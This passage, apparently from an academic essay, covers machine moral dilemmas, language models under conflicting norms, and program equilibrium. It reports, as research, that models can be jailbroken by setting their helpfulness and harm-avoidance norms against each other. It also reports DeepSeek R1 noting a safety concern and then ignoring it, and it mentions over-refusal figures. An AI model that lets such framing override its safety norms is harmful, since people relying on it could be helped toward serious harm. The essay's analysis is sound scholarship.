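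The four agents in the table had scores for rescues, whereas Dargasz's robot represents separate obligations, each with the fact that gave rise to it. If it has learned both rules but no priority between them, and someone on the bridge is blocking the way to someone in the water, it has two obligations that it cannot meet together and nothing that determines which one gives way. It uses a logic from John Horty in which two such rules support two rival sets of conclusions, rather than cancelling out or averaging to a score of 6.

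The robot may learn a bad priority. A robot that has learned to put rescue first would push someone off the bridge to reach a drowning person, and Dargasz says that this robot is arguably reasoning soundly. Many people would be horrified, but the architecture doesn't rule it out, because the robot learns whatever its judge teaches.

Priorities also don't help with the two residents, because both of the care robot's obligations come from the same rule, "if someone has fallen, help them", and a rule cannot have priority over itself. A judge who told the robot that it should have gone to the right would be teaching it something false. The judge should say nothing about the robot's choice and leave the two obligations unranked.

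### Looking for a way out first

Yaacov (2025), in *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, complains that researchers treat every morally significant choice as a dilemma. A machine that does the same wastes effort on ordinary conflicts, but one that overlooks a real dilemma is morally blind. Yaacov proposes a system of language models that would try to resolve a conflict before accepting it as a real dilemma. The proposal is a conceptual sketch, and Yaacov acknowledges that much of it is unspecified.

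The system would begin with three strategies that Yaacov takes from the philosopher Daniel Statman. *Integration* satisfies everyone. If one patient wants a breeze and another is sensitive to cold, a robot nurse can put a quiet fan beside the first and leave the window shut. *Compromise* gives each side part of what it asks for. *Compensation* sets one claim aside but fully makes up for the loss. If none of these works, the system would gather more facts and arguments, weigh all the reasons, and choose the act with the strongest support. It would also record that the losing side may be owed an apology or some form of repair.

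This order is sensible, but in the corridor every stage would fail. The robot cannot save both residents, half a rescue is no use to either, and nobody can fully compensate a dead person. Weighing the reasons would not help either, because they are equally strong or impossible to compare. Yaacov lists what the system should do when the weights are close or contested as an open question. So the system might correctly label the case a dilemma and record that it would owe someone an apology, but still have no way to decide whom to save.

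Yaacov uses "dilemma" to mean a situation in which every option involves a serious moral loss and no solution preserves every legitimate claim. This includes cases in which one side has clearly stronger reasons. Those cases are not genuine dilemmas in McConnell's sense, because one requirement overrides the other.

### Handing the choice to a person

The philosopher Ruth Chang has suggested that a machine facing a hard choice should stop and wait for human input. Wang objects that waiting would defeat the purpose of many machines and could be dangerous in a moving car. Waiting could also kill both residents in the corridor case.

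Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose a more careful plan for handing over control, in which designers of self-driving vehicles specify in advance which conflicts a vehicle may settle by itself and which it must pass on. In their example, a car on a motorway has the goals of reducing emissions, saving time and helping traffic flow smoothly. The designers treat these goals as incomparable and allow the car to make any trade-off among them. But its driver has agreed to a journey at most 20 percent longer. If the car is 85 percent confident that the journey will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do. If it is 70 percent confident that it will have to leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

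A handover takes time, so the car would also have to estimate the last moment an answer would be useful, and prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case none came. It would have to explain the conflict in terms the person taking over could grasp quickly, and keep a record of conflicts it could not resolve. Rakow and colleagues have designed this system but not built it. They hope that most of the work will happen earlier, when designers simulate possible conflicts and discuss them with the people affected.

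In the motorway example, the car calls the driver when it is about to break a limit she has set, but it can settle a conflict between incomparable goals alone. This is probably wise, since such goals are very common and a driver who had to settle every conflict between time and emissions would switch the system off. The paper's definition of conflict also doesn't distinguish incomparable goals from a simple tie, because it only requires the agent to believe that no available strategy clearly does better than the others.

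The definition is more useful for separating actual conflicts from those an agent only believes it is in. Rakow and colleagues draw this distinction, noting that an agent may have missed a solution or misread the situation. Better sensors or a message from another vehicle could correct the mistake. For example, the care robot might believe it can reach only one resident when a nurse is already on her way to the other. Handing over to someone who can see the whole building would then save both.

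If the conflict is real, a person is no better able to resolve it than a machine. A remote operator who took over the care robot would see two residents equally in need and have no reason to choose one over the other. She would be in the night nurse's position, but with less time. She can certainly owe the residents help and answer for what she does, which the robot may not be able to do. It is unclear whether that is a reason to involve her. The residents would have a person responsible for the choice, but she would have to live with a death that nobody could have prevented.

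### Incomplete preferences and moral claims

An agent with incomplete preferences may have no moral problem. Someone who cannot rank Lisbon and Barcelona, even after a small cut in the price of one flight, has incommensurable options but no moral requirement to choose either city. The same is true of the choice between apples and oranges. An agent faces a moral dilemma only if there are moral requirements on both sides, and the small-improvement test does not check for them.

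A dilemma does not need incommensurable options either. If defenders of dilemmas are right, a tie between equal claims can also be a dilemma, so complete preferences do not rule dilemmas out. The test cannot settle whether the nurse thinks the two residents' claims are equal. If she says she would not have to go left even if it also saved that resident from a bruised elbow, she may think that lives are incommensurable. Or she may think that each resident deserves an equal chance of rescue, and that a bruise is too trivial to take that chance away from someone. The test works only if she is comparing how good the outcomes are, and she may be thinking about fairness instead.

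So a machine that passed the test would have shown that it ranks its options incompletely, in a way that a coarse scale does not explain. Dargasz's robot, which has two rules and no priority between them, meets more of the requirements for a dilemma because it represents its obligations separately and could report that it met one and not the other. But these are still only obligations in its program, and their structure does not show that they bind the robot.

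An incomplete ranking may not reflect anything about the values involved. An engineer might leave two rescues unranked because she thought hard about them and concluded that no ranking is justified, or because she never got round to that part of the program. The resulting robots could run identical code, and both would pass the small-improvement test.

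## What language models do when norms conflict

The engineers in the earlier examples knew which rules they had given the care robot, even if they had not ranked them all. If a language model controlled the robot, they would know much less. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn to continue text by training on vast amounts of human writing. Developers then train them further until their answers are mostly helpful, honest and harmless. No one writes down how much honesty to give up for how much kindness. If the robot went left when the two residents fell, the engineers could not point to a rule that sent it there, and testing the robot might have been their only way to find out that it would go left.

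A language model is still a program. Training fixes a very large set of numbers that determine, for any input text, how likely each possible next word is. So the model is a function with a source of random numbers attached, like a player in game theory who randomises. But the model receives only a description of a situation. "Two residents have fallen" and "two people in our care are on the floor" can report the same event, yet the model may respond to them differently. Tversky and Kahneman found that people also choose differently when the same responses to a disease are described in different words, but a rational player would not.

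We can read a programmed robot's rules and see whether any of them settles a conflict. With a language model, researchers mostly have to infer the norms from its answers, and if the answers change with the wording of the question, it is unclear what to infer.

### Habits without deliberation

Millière (2025), in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*, argues that training gives models habits of response but no capacity to reason about conflicts between norms. In one common method, people compare several answers to the same request. Developers train a second model to predict these preferences, then train the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Millière calls the resulting alignment shallow because it makes unwanted abilities harder to reach without removing them, and because it carries over reliably only to requests like those used in training. When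 a request triggers both the habit of helping and the habit of avoiding harm, the wording determines which is stronger, and the model does not reason about which should take priority.

People can often reflect on conflicting norms before acting. Drawing on Ross, Millière holds that someone whose duties conflict can usually work out which one overrides the other. Psychologists distinguish quick, intuitive responses from slower reflection that can overrule them. If a supposed colleague calls an office worker and begs for access to confidential files to meet a deadline, her first impulse may be to help. But she can also ask herself what would happen if she refused, or whether there is a safer way to meet the deadline.

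Millière's main evidence is that people can get a model to produce material it would normally withhold by deliberately setting its norms against each other. Some models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which looks more like deliberation. Millière tested one of them, DeepSeek's R1, which was among the best models at general reasoning when he wrote. In some of his examples, R1 mentioned a safety concern in its written reasoning and then ignored it in its answer. He concludes that better general reasoning does not automatically make a model able to handle conflicts between norms. A system with that ability would reliably notice such conflicts, judge how much each norm matters in the circumstances, resolve the conflict in a principled way, and act on its conclusion.

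Millière sees more promise in deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method that trains a model to reason about written safety policies before it answers. OpenAI's o1 model, trained this way, complied with fewer harmful requests and refused fewer legitimate ones, but he does not think this has solved the problem.

Millière's comparison with people is open to challenge. If the office worker hands over the files, he says she could have deliberated but was too rushed or stressed. If a model makes a similar mistake, he concludes that it lacks the capacity to deliberate. We can't tell from the mistake alone which explanation is right. He points out that computers don't suffer from stress or time pressure, but other conditions may impair models, such as requests unlike anything in their training. On his account, these are exactly the requests they mishandle. I think his examples show that the models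 handled conflicts unreliably. To show that they cannot deliberate at all, he would need evidence that they also fail when nobody is trying to mislead them.

Millière's argument is about conflicts that have right answers. He accepts that irresolvable dilemmas, such as Sophie's choice, may exist. But a model that helps someone do serious harm because the request sounded respectable has made the wrong choice. Even a model with all the deliberative ability he asks for would be no better able than the night nurse to choose between two residents with equal claims who fell at once.

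### Priorities that shift with context

In *Are Dilemmas and Conflicts in LLM Alignment Solvable?*, Tang, Liu and colleagues (2026) sort a wider range of conflicts into five types. ("LLM" stands for "large language model".)

| Type | What conflicts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Instruction** | Two instructions | A user asks for a summary of her emails without names, then asks who sent one of them |
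| **Information** | What the model learned in training and what it has just looked up | The two sources name different British prime ministers |
| **Ethics** | Two moral theories | The trolley problem |
| **Value** | Two things worth having | A system that monitors medical research finds faked data, but sick children depend on the drug |
| **Preference** | Different people's tastes | The model has to judge a short story that one reader would love and another would hate |

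Only some of these conflicts could be moral dilemmas. If a model has an out-of-date name for the prime minister, the problem is factual and has a right answer.

Tang and colleagues represent a model's priorities as a graph. Each instruction or value is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if the model favours A when the two conflict in a given context. Asimov's three laws of robotics form a simple chain, with human safety first, then obedience, then the robot's own survival. A language model's arrows may change direction depending on the user, the earlier conversation, or any outside sources the model has consulted. Creativity might rank above accuracy for a novelist but below it for a researcher. The arrows can also form a loop, with A above B, B above C and C above A.

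If a model's priorities form a loop within one context, they break the transitivity axiom, so no utility function could represent them. If all three values conflicted at once, the model would rank another of them above whichever one it followed. Such a loop isn't enough to make a moral dilemma, though it looks a little like one. Someone with circular tastes in ice cream has the same problem, but she isn't morally required to choose any flavour.

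The graph represents the nurse's kind of conflict less well. An arrow records which value the model favours when forced to choose, so nearly every pair of values will have one. If we measure preference by probability, a model that gives "left" a 51 percent chance gets the same arrow as one that gives it 99 percent. Wang's identification problem, that an agent may fail to recognise options it cannot rank, therefore affects the graph too.

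The right order of priorities also depends on the circumstances, so a shift in the graph is not always a fault. Shifts are worrying when nothing relevant has changed, or when someone causes them to get round a model's safety rules. Tang and colleagues suggest that models check users' claims against trustworthy outside sources. This would help if the claims were false, but if two residents really have fallen, checking will only confirm it. Tang and colleagues argue from examples and do not chart any actual model's priorities, so the graph remains a way of thinking about the problem.

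They also suggest that some dilemmas may be "philosophically irreducible", because centuries of moral philosophy have not produced an agreed answer. They leave open whether a model should then refuse to answer, set out several points of view, or let users choose its priorities in advance. However, a question can have an answer even if people disagree about it. In the trolley problem, a utilitarian thinks we ought to divert the trolley, and a strict opponent of killing thinks we ought not to. Neither thinks we are required to do both. Their disagreement may never end, but it does not show that anyone faces two conflicting requirements, neither of which overrides the other.

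### How much the answers vary

For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. They gave the posts to GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5. Each model could blame the narrator, the other party, everyone or no one, or give no verdict. The researchers then changed how the story was told or how they asked for the verdict, while trying to keep the quarrel itself the same.

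| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| **Nothing (repeated runs)** | 8.3% |
| **Small irrelevant details** | 7.5% |
| **An added remark favouring one side** | 10.8% |
| **The point of view of the story** | 24.3% |
| **The order (explanation before verdict)** | 22.8% |
| **The place of the instructions** | 22.5% |
| **The instructions (left out altogether)** | 55.0% |

The last three figures come from a sample of 100 posts. Adding irrelevant details made no more difference than asking the same question again, which is reassuring. Retelling the story in the third person, or in a more neutral first person, made a much larger difference. Some of that may be reasonable, since we often discount what people say about their own quarrels. Changing the verdict because the same instructions appeared in a different place is harder to excuse.

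The 55 percent figure is probably too high. Without instructions, the models gave free-form advice, and another model sorted it into verdicts. When two people sorted a sample of this advice, they agreed only 66 percent of the time.

Pairs of models agreed on 63 to 77 percent of the posts. Verdicts that blamed everyone or no one were the most likely to change, which suggests that the instability is concentrated in less clear-cut cases. Four models that reason before answering still changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts when the researchers varied the instructions.

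Newer models look steadier in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026), which covers five of them, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Madur wrote 100 scenarios and ran each with reasoning switched on and with it off or at its lowest setting. Ten scenarios came in two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on both in at least nine of the ten. The scenarios weren't meant to mislead the models, so this gives some support to the reply to Millière. But ten pairs are very few, and giving the same answer twice is much easier than weighing two norms well.

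With reasoning off, all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance. On average, 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed on these scenarios, rising to 6.7 with reasoning on. Reasoning may have increased agreement, but Madur chose these 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed about them, so a second round of answers might have shown more agreement even without reasoning.

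Madur also asked each model to name the moral theory behind its verdict. Switching on reasoning changed the verdict in 1 to 9 percent of scenarios, depending on the model, and the named theory in 9 to 19 percent. The named theories were less stable than the verdicts, which is a reason not to treat the theory a model names as the cause of its verdict.

### Declining to choose

Madur's models had to give one of two verdicts, so they could not answer that neither option was right. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models could decline to judge, but they rarely did when asked for a verdict. With no instructions to judge, 21 percent of the answers contained no verdict, compared with 2 percent or less when the researchers asked for one, in the versions they compared.

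*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports the closest experiment to the care home case. Nine models chose which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in ways such as age, drinking habits and number of dependants. In one test, the researchers used 14 pairs of patients that people had already judged, and put each pair to the models 60 times. About 17 percent of the people's choices went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6.2 percent for the eight models included in the comparison.

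The researchers take this as a sign that models are too decisive, but the comparison is not quite fair. They compared many different people with one model answering many times, and a single person who answered 60 times might be just as consistent. They also added a third option, such as tossing a coin, and report that the models lacked indecision where people often hesitate. This is stronger evidence that the models are too decisive, because a coin toss might be the fairest way to choose between the two residents, and a robot run by one of these models would probably pick one without it.

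Models sometimes answer that a case cannot be resolved. In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family on 680 ambiguous moral scenarios, and it recognised the ambiguity in 16 percent of them. It also called 5 of 587 fairly clear-cut scenarios irresolvable, which rose to 32 when the researchers put four worked examples before each question. Since the scenarios were the same, at least some of the extra "irresolvable" verdicts came from the examples rather than the cases.

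### What developers tell their models to do

Developers could in principle write down the ranking that training leaves out. OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. In the October 2025 edition, OpenAI (2025) acknowledges that its goals of empowering users and developers, preventing serious harm, and protecting its licence to operate can conflict. To handle the trade-offs, it tells its models to follow a chain of command. Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* describes the order in an earlier edition: OpenAI's own rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, which it does not want its models to pursue autonomously.

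The chain of command ranks the people who give instructions, and it works well when two of them disagree. If a user asks for something that OpenAI's rules forbid, the model should follow the rules. But the chain of command cannot settle a conflict between two requirements with the same authority, such as helping one resident and helping another when both fall at once.

The written rules can also contradict each other. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve the company's IT costs. The researchers scored the answers of twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI by how strongly each answer favoured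 either value. On more than 70,000 requests, most of the models diverged substantially. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so the figure does not measure how often models disagree in everyday use.

Zhang and colleagues then used three models to check the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. All five answers broke or arguably broke the Spec for 1.1 percent of a random sample of the requests, and for 5.1 percent of a sample on which OpenAI's models had disagreed sharply. In such cases, the researchers found some principles that directly contradicted each other and others that were open to several interpretations. The three checking models agreed with each other only about 70 percent of the time.

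For a model trained on such a document, this is a conflict in the weak sense, between norms its makers gave it. The makers may have a duty to fix the document.

### What a model's answers are evidence of

The nurse's two requirements do not contradict each other, so an agent can face a dilemma without being inconsistent. The nurse could also be inconsistent without facing a dilemma, for example if she said at midnight that she ought to help the first resident and at one o'clock that she had no such duty.

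Studies that count contradictions measure reversals of this kind. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, told three fairly small models to reason within a single school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and asked each model three related questions about each scenario. They translated the answers into formal logic and compared them in pairs. In the worst cases, 78 percent of the pairs contained a contradiction. With only three answers per scenario, this is weak evidence about models in general. The questions also raised slightly different moral tensions, so some of the answers may have differed for good reason. But even a reliable 78 percent would be evidence of muddled reasoning. A model that sends the robot left on Monday and right on Tuesday may have been swayed by the wording, or it may have picked arbitrarily between two equal claims, as the nurse might.

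Consistency does not show good judgment either. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues collected 156 conflicts of duty from classic novels and used a logic program to check that a character could meet either duty but not both. They trained the Gemma model to argue about these conflicts and rewarded the arguments that the model itself rated best. Swapping the order of the options changed the model's verdict in 14.3 percent of the ambiguous scenarios before training and 6.6 percent afterwards. But its accuracy at picking out the moral of a fable fell slightly, from 56.5 to 53.4 percent. When given each side of a quarrel separately, it sided with the narrator about as often as before.

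The same training made "must" and "should" much more common in the model's answers, because the model rated arguments that used them more highly. Developers could presumably make "I'm sorry" more common in the same way. Language models learn from human writing, in which people who have made terrible choices often express regret, so we should expect a model to express regret whether or not it feels anything or has left a claim unmet. We can therefore infer little from the words. The Mistral model, for example, expressed regret in identical words once with compensation and once without.

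A better sign would be a model that reported the same unmet requirement however the question was worded, and that kept trying to make amends without being prompted. This would be fairly good evidence that the model had a stable norm and kept track of breaking it, but it would not settle whether the model had owed the resident in room 12 anything.

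## Programming agents for socially good outcomes

Game theorists usually take the players as given and ask what they will do, whereas a designer can choose the players. If a fully specified rational player is equivalent to a program, a designer who wants to prevent a social dilemma can change the program's goal, its payoffs, or how it responds to others.

Two neighbouring care homes might each have a robot that stands idle for much of the night and could answer alarms next door. A robot that is lent out wears out faster and may be away when its own residents need it. Every evening, the software at each home either offers the robot to the neighbour or withholds it. If the payoffs are the same as Tanya's and Cinque's, the homes get 3 each if both lend and 1 each if neither does: if only one lends, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Like the two prisoners, the homes end up with 1 each.

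### Cooperating with your own kind

The philosopher David Gauthier thought that a rational agent could escape this result by becoming a *constrained maximiser*, which cooperates with agents it expects to cooperate and defects against the rest. *Preference's Progress* (MacIntosh 1991) explains that if agents can see each other's dispositions, others will defect against an agent known to defect, while an agent known to cooperate with its own kind will get cooperation from them. An agent therefore does better with the second disposition.

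This explanation assumes perfect information, but real software would sometimes misjudge a neighbour. To work out how accurate it has to be, suppose that a share r of the homes in a large city use a constrained program, that the others always withhold, and that homes meet in random pairs. When two constrained programs meet, they recognise each other with probability p and both lend. When a constrained program meets a home that always withholds, it mistakes that home for a constrained one with probability q and lends its robot for nothing in return. In all other cases, both withhold.

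A constrained program meets its own kind with probability r and then gets 3 with probability p and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 + 2p. With probability 1 − r it meets one of the others and gets 0 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − q. Overall it expects

r(1 + 2p) + (1 − r)(1 − q) = 1 + 2rp − (1 − r)q.

A program that always withholds gets 5 if a constrained program mistakenly lends to it, and 1 in every other case, so it expects

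1 + 4rq.

Constraint pays if the first amount is larger, that is, if 2rp > 4rq + (1 − r)q. The right-hand side equals (1 + 3r)q, so the condition is

p/q > (1 + 3r)/(2r).

If half the homes use constrained programs, those programs do better on average than unconstrained ones only when recognition is more than 2.5 times as likely as exploitation. If the probability of recognition (p) is 0.8 and the probability of exploitation (q) is 0.2, the ratio is 4, and the expected payoff is 1.7 for a constrained program and 1.4 for an unconstrained one. If p is 0.6 and q is 0.3, the ratio is 2, and the expected payoffs are 1.45 and 1.6 respectively.

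| Share of constrained programs (r) | p/q must exceed |
|---|---|
| **0.1** | 6.5 |
| **0.25** | 3.5 |
| **0.5** | 2.5 |
| **Nearly 1** | just over 2 |

The first home to install a constrained program has nobody to cooperate with, so the program can only leave it worse off. With p/q at 4, a home benefits from the constraint once more than a fifth of the homes have adopted it. No single owner can reach that share, but a manufacturer that supplied a quarter of the city's robots could reach it with one software update.

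MacIntosh objects that constraint is not really rational. Once the other agent has made its choice, a constrained maximiser gains nothing more from its disposition and would do better to drop it and defect. If it is free to do that, the others have no reason to trust it. If it isn't free, its disposition makes it cooperate, but this does not show that cooperating is rational. The objection is serious for people, who can change their minds. It matters less for a care robot, because the robot will run whatever program it has. The neighbours' more practical worry is that the owner might swap the program after they have inspected it.

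MacIntosh's account also shows that a successful program may be rather unpleasant. The most profitable disposition allows an agent to defect whenever the other agent will still cooperate. A home with such a program would borrow a robot every night from a neighbour who always lent, and never lend one in return.

In his 1992 book *Artificial Morality*, Peter Danielson had "moral robots", which were short programs, play games of this kind. In a later encyclopedia entry surveying the field, also called *Artificial Morality*, he writes that his early work expected ethics to solve problems that are impossible in game theory, such as cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma played once. Later authors expected less. In a repeated game, infinitely many strategies can be in equilibrium, so the task changes from finding the best strategy to selecting one of many workable norms. Danielson also reports that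 simulations and experiments tend to increase the importance of reciprocity and fairness at the expense of altruism, which alone does not solve common social dilemmas. A trusting neighbour who always lends, for example, gives everyone else a reason to withhold.

### Programs that read each other

Recognition would be perfect if each program could read the other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, builds on John von Neumann's observation that a computer program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read. Suppose that each home submits a program to a shared computer, which lets each program compare its own text with the other's. One possible program follows this rule:

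*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise defect.*

If both homes submit this program, the texts match, both robots go out on loan and each home gets 3. If one home submits anything else, the texts differ, the neighbour's program withholds its robot, and the home that switched gets at most 1. Neither home can gain by changing its program alone, so the pair is an equilibrium, which Tennenholtz calls a *program equilibrium*. The homes need not play repeatedly or care about each other. The rule also avoids the problem that made the perfectly rational program fail in the matching game, because it compares the two texts without predicting what either program will do.

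The idea existed before it was named. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

Tennenholtz also proves a more general theorem. Programs like this can hold the players to any outcome they could reach by choosing their moves independently, including at random, as long as each player gets at least what they could secure if the others did their worst, which is 1 in our example. So the two programs could make the first home always lend and the second lend with a probability of 40 percent. The first home would expect 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and the second 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 5 = 4.2. If either home submitted a different program, the other's would withhold, and the home that switched would get at most 1. This arrangement is therefore also an equilibrium, as is a pair of programs that never lend. Letting programs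 read each other makes cooperation possible but doesn't ensure that the terms are fair, and somebody still has to choose which programs to submit.

Comparing texts is also a crude test. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that an irrelevant change to one program, such as an added comment, is enough to make the other defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call equilibria based on this test "extremely fragile", since two groups might write slightly different versions of the same rule. If two manufacturers with identical intentions did this, their robots would never help each other.

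Researchers have tried two ways to judge a program by its behaviour instead of its text. One is to look for a proof of how it will behave. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes a program called DupocBot, which defects unless it finds a proof, no longer than a set length, that its opponent will cooperate. Andrew Critch and colleagues showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the permitted length is large enough. This is surprising because each copy has to prove that the other cooperates, and the other cooperates only if it finds the same kind of proof. In practice, it may be impossible to prove much about an opponent such as a large neural network.

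The other way is to run the opponent's program and see what it does. Two programs that each begin by running the other would never finish, so Oesterheld's program cooperates at once with a small probability, say 5 percent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, the first simulates the second, which may simulate the first, and so on until one of them cooperates without simulating. That move is then copied back up the chain, so both cooperate. On average the chain has only 20 links. A program that always defects will exploit this one 5 percent of the time, for an average payoff of 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2, much less than the 3 it would have got by cooperating.

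Simulation is harder with three homes. If each program has to simulate two others, new simulations start faster than old ones end. A program may also be unable to tell whom to punish, because a second home that withholds in a simulation could be either cheating or punishing the third for cheating. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which lets them coordinate how deep their simulations go. They also prove that without such a sequence, programs that rely on simulation cannot reach every outcome that Tennenholtz's theorem allows.

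Most real agents know only some things about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for which program its opponent might be. The model becomes Tennenholtz's setting with full information and the ordinary prisoner's dilemma with none. In their experiments, more transparency increased both the amount of cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the amount that emerged when the more successful programs gradually became more common. This fits the calculation about constrained maximisers, since better information raises p and lowers q.

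### Changing the payoffs

A designer who cannot make the programs transparent may be able to change what they gain and lose. Governments do this when they tax pollution or charge drivers for using busy roads, but they have the power to impose the charge. Davoust and Rovatsos (2020), in *Social Contracts for Non-Cooperative Games*, ask when self-interested agents would accept such a scheme voluntarily. They require a contract to meet three conditions:

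- Agents who pursue their own interests under the contract bring about an outcome as good, by the chosen moral standard, as the best one in the original game.
- The contract only redistributes what the game produces, so nobody has to subsidise it.
- Every agent expects to do at least as well with the contract as without it.

Their main theorem is that such a contract exists for every game if the moral standard is total welfare, the sum of everyone's payoffs. The proof shows how to build one. Without a contract, the two care homes would get 1 each. The best total is 6, when both lend, which is 4 more than the 2 they would otherwise get between them. We divide the extra 4 equally, so each home gets 3 if both lend. For every other outcome, we divide the total in the same proportions, which here means equally.

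| | Neighbour lends | Neighbour withholds |
|---|---|---|
| **Home lends** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Home withholds** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

A home that withholds its robot while borrowing the neighbour's has to pay the neighbour 2.5. Lending is now the better choice whatever the neighbour does, so each home gets 3 instead of 1.

This construction does not always make the best act dominant, although Davoust and Rovatsos claim that it does. Suppose a home gets 3.5 for withholding alone, 3 if both lend, 2 if neither does, and 0 for lending alone. This is still a prisoner's dilemma. Under the contract, each home gets 3 if both lend, 1.75 if only one does, and 2 if neither does. A home that expects its neighbour to withhold should then withhold too, so the bad outcome is still an equilibrium. A larger payment fixes this. If a home that withholds alone has to pay the lender 2.25, it keeps only 1.25,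 and lending is dominant again. The theorem therefore still holds, at least if there is no limit on the fines a contract can impose, but the published construction needs correcting.

The contract relies on other assumptions too. The payoffs must be something that agents can hand over, such as money. All the agents must know how they would play without the contract, since otherwise each might overestimate what it would get without one and refuse to sign. Davoust and Rovatsos think software is more likely than people to have this knowledge, because programs could share their decision procedures while negotiating. Something must also enforce the payments, and Davoust and Rovatsos suggest that technical mechanisms could do this for short-lived agreements without any ruler.

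The theorem fails for every moral standard that sometimes prefers a smaller total. Suppose one home alone decides between an arrangement that gives it 10 and its neighbour 1, and another that gives each of them 4. If we care most about the worse-off home, the second arrangement is better. But the first home would not agree to any contract that does as well by that standard. The total is at most 11, so a contract that gives the neighbour 4 leaves the first home with at most 7, and it can get 10 by refusing to sign. In games where the agents would otherwise waste something, a contract can transfer the savings to whoever has least. But Davoust and Rovatsos prove that this improvement can be arbitrarily small compared with what fairness would require.

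Davoust and Rovatsos also say that an agent in a social dilemma faces a moral dilemma between what is right and what is best for itself, and that a designer who could program it either way faces one as well. In the strict sense, a conflict between morality and self-interest is not a moral dilemma, because only one side is a moral requirement. The designer, however, may face two moral requirements, since she may have promised to serve the interests of the home that bought the robot and may also owe something to the residents next door. This would be a moral dilemma only if neither requirement overrode the other, which is not obvious.

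### Changing the goal

The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers thinks designers often go wrong when they specify what an agent should maximise. A utility function can include other people's welfare or a dislike of inequality, but Kuipers observes in *How Can We Trust a Robot?* that it usually represents only the agent's own expected reward. The article gives an example from the film *Robot & Frank*, in which a robot that looks after an elderly man must keep him active and healthy, and does so by helping him resume his career as a jewel thief.

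Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, argues that such omissions do lasting damage. Cooperation makes people vulnerable to their partners, so it depends on trust. If an algorithm's utility function takes no account of trust, cooperation or the welfare of society, the algorithm will choose acts that exploit cooperative partners, who will then be less willing to cooperate with anyone in future. A home that withheld its robot tonight would gain 2, but the table would not include the later loss if the neighbour stopped answering the telephone. Kuipers leaves open how to define a utility function that is sensitive to trust and simple enough for a robot to use in real time.

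A simpler change is to program each robot to count both homes equally. If it scores each outcome by the average of the two payoffs, the scores are 3 if both lend, 2.5 if only one does and 1 if neither does. These are the numbers in the contract table, so lending is dominant for the same reason. But no money changes hands, so if the neighbour's program is selfish, this robot will still go out on loan and the home that owns it will get 0, even though the robot scores the outcome as 2.5.

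The same issue arises when a programmer trains a learning system with rewards of 3, 2.5 and 1 in place of the selfish payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. As Davoust and Rovatsos note, training rewards don't have to correspond to anything tangible, so nobody has to balance a budget. A system that learned well from those rewards would lend whether or not the neighbour did. That would be good for the two homes taken together, but an owner might stop using the system after a few nights of getting nothing back.

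Even perfectly unselfish agents can lack a reason to choose the actions that are best for everyone. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, illustrate this with a game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose "high" or "low". They get 2 each if both choose high, 1 each if both choose low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses high, but standard game theory cannot explain why they should. High is better only if the other player also chooses it, and the other player faces the same problem. Making the players care about each other does not help, because they already receive the same payoff in every outcome.

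As we have just seen, weighting both players equally makes cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, so Gold and Colman are mistaken when they say it produces a Hi-Lo game. But they are right about some versions of the dilemma. With payoffs of 3.5, 3, 2 and 0, equal weighting gives 3 if both lend, 1.75 if only one does and 2 if neither does. Two homes that cared about each other as much as themselves could then both withhold, each correctly believing that lending alone would make things worse.

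Their solution is *team reasoning*. A team reasoner asks what *we* should do, whereas an ordinary player asks what she should do given what the others will probably do. The team reasoner looks for the combination of acts that is best for the group and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo, the best combination is for both players to choose high, so a team reasoner who knows that the other player is one too chooses high. In the same way, both homes would lend in either version of the dilemma.

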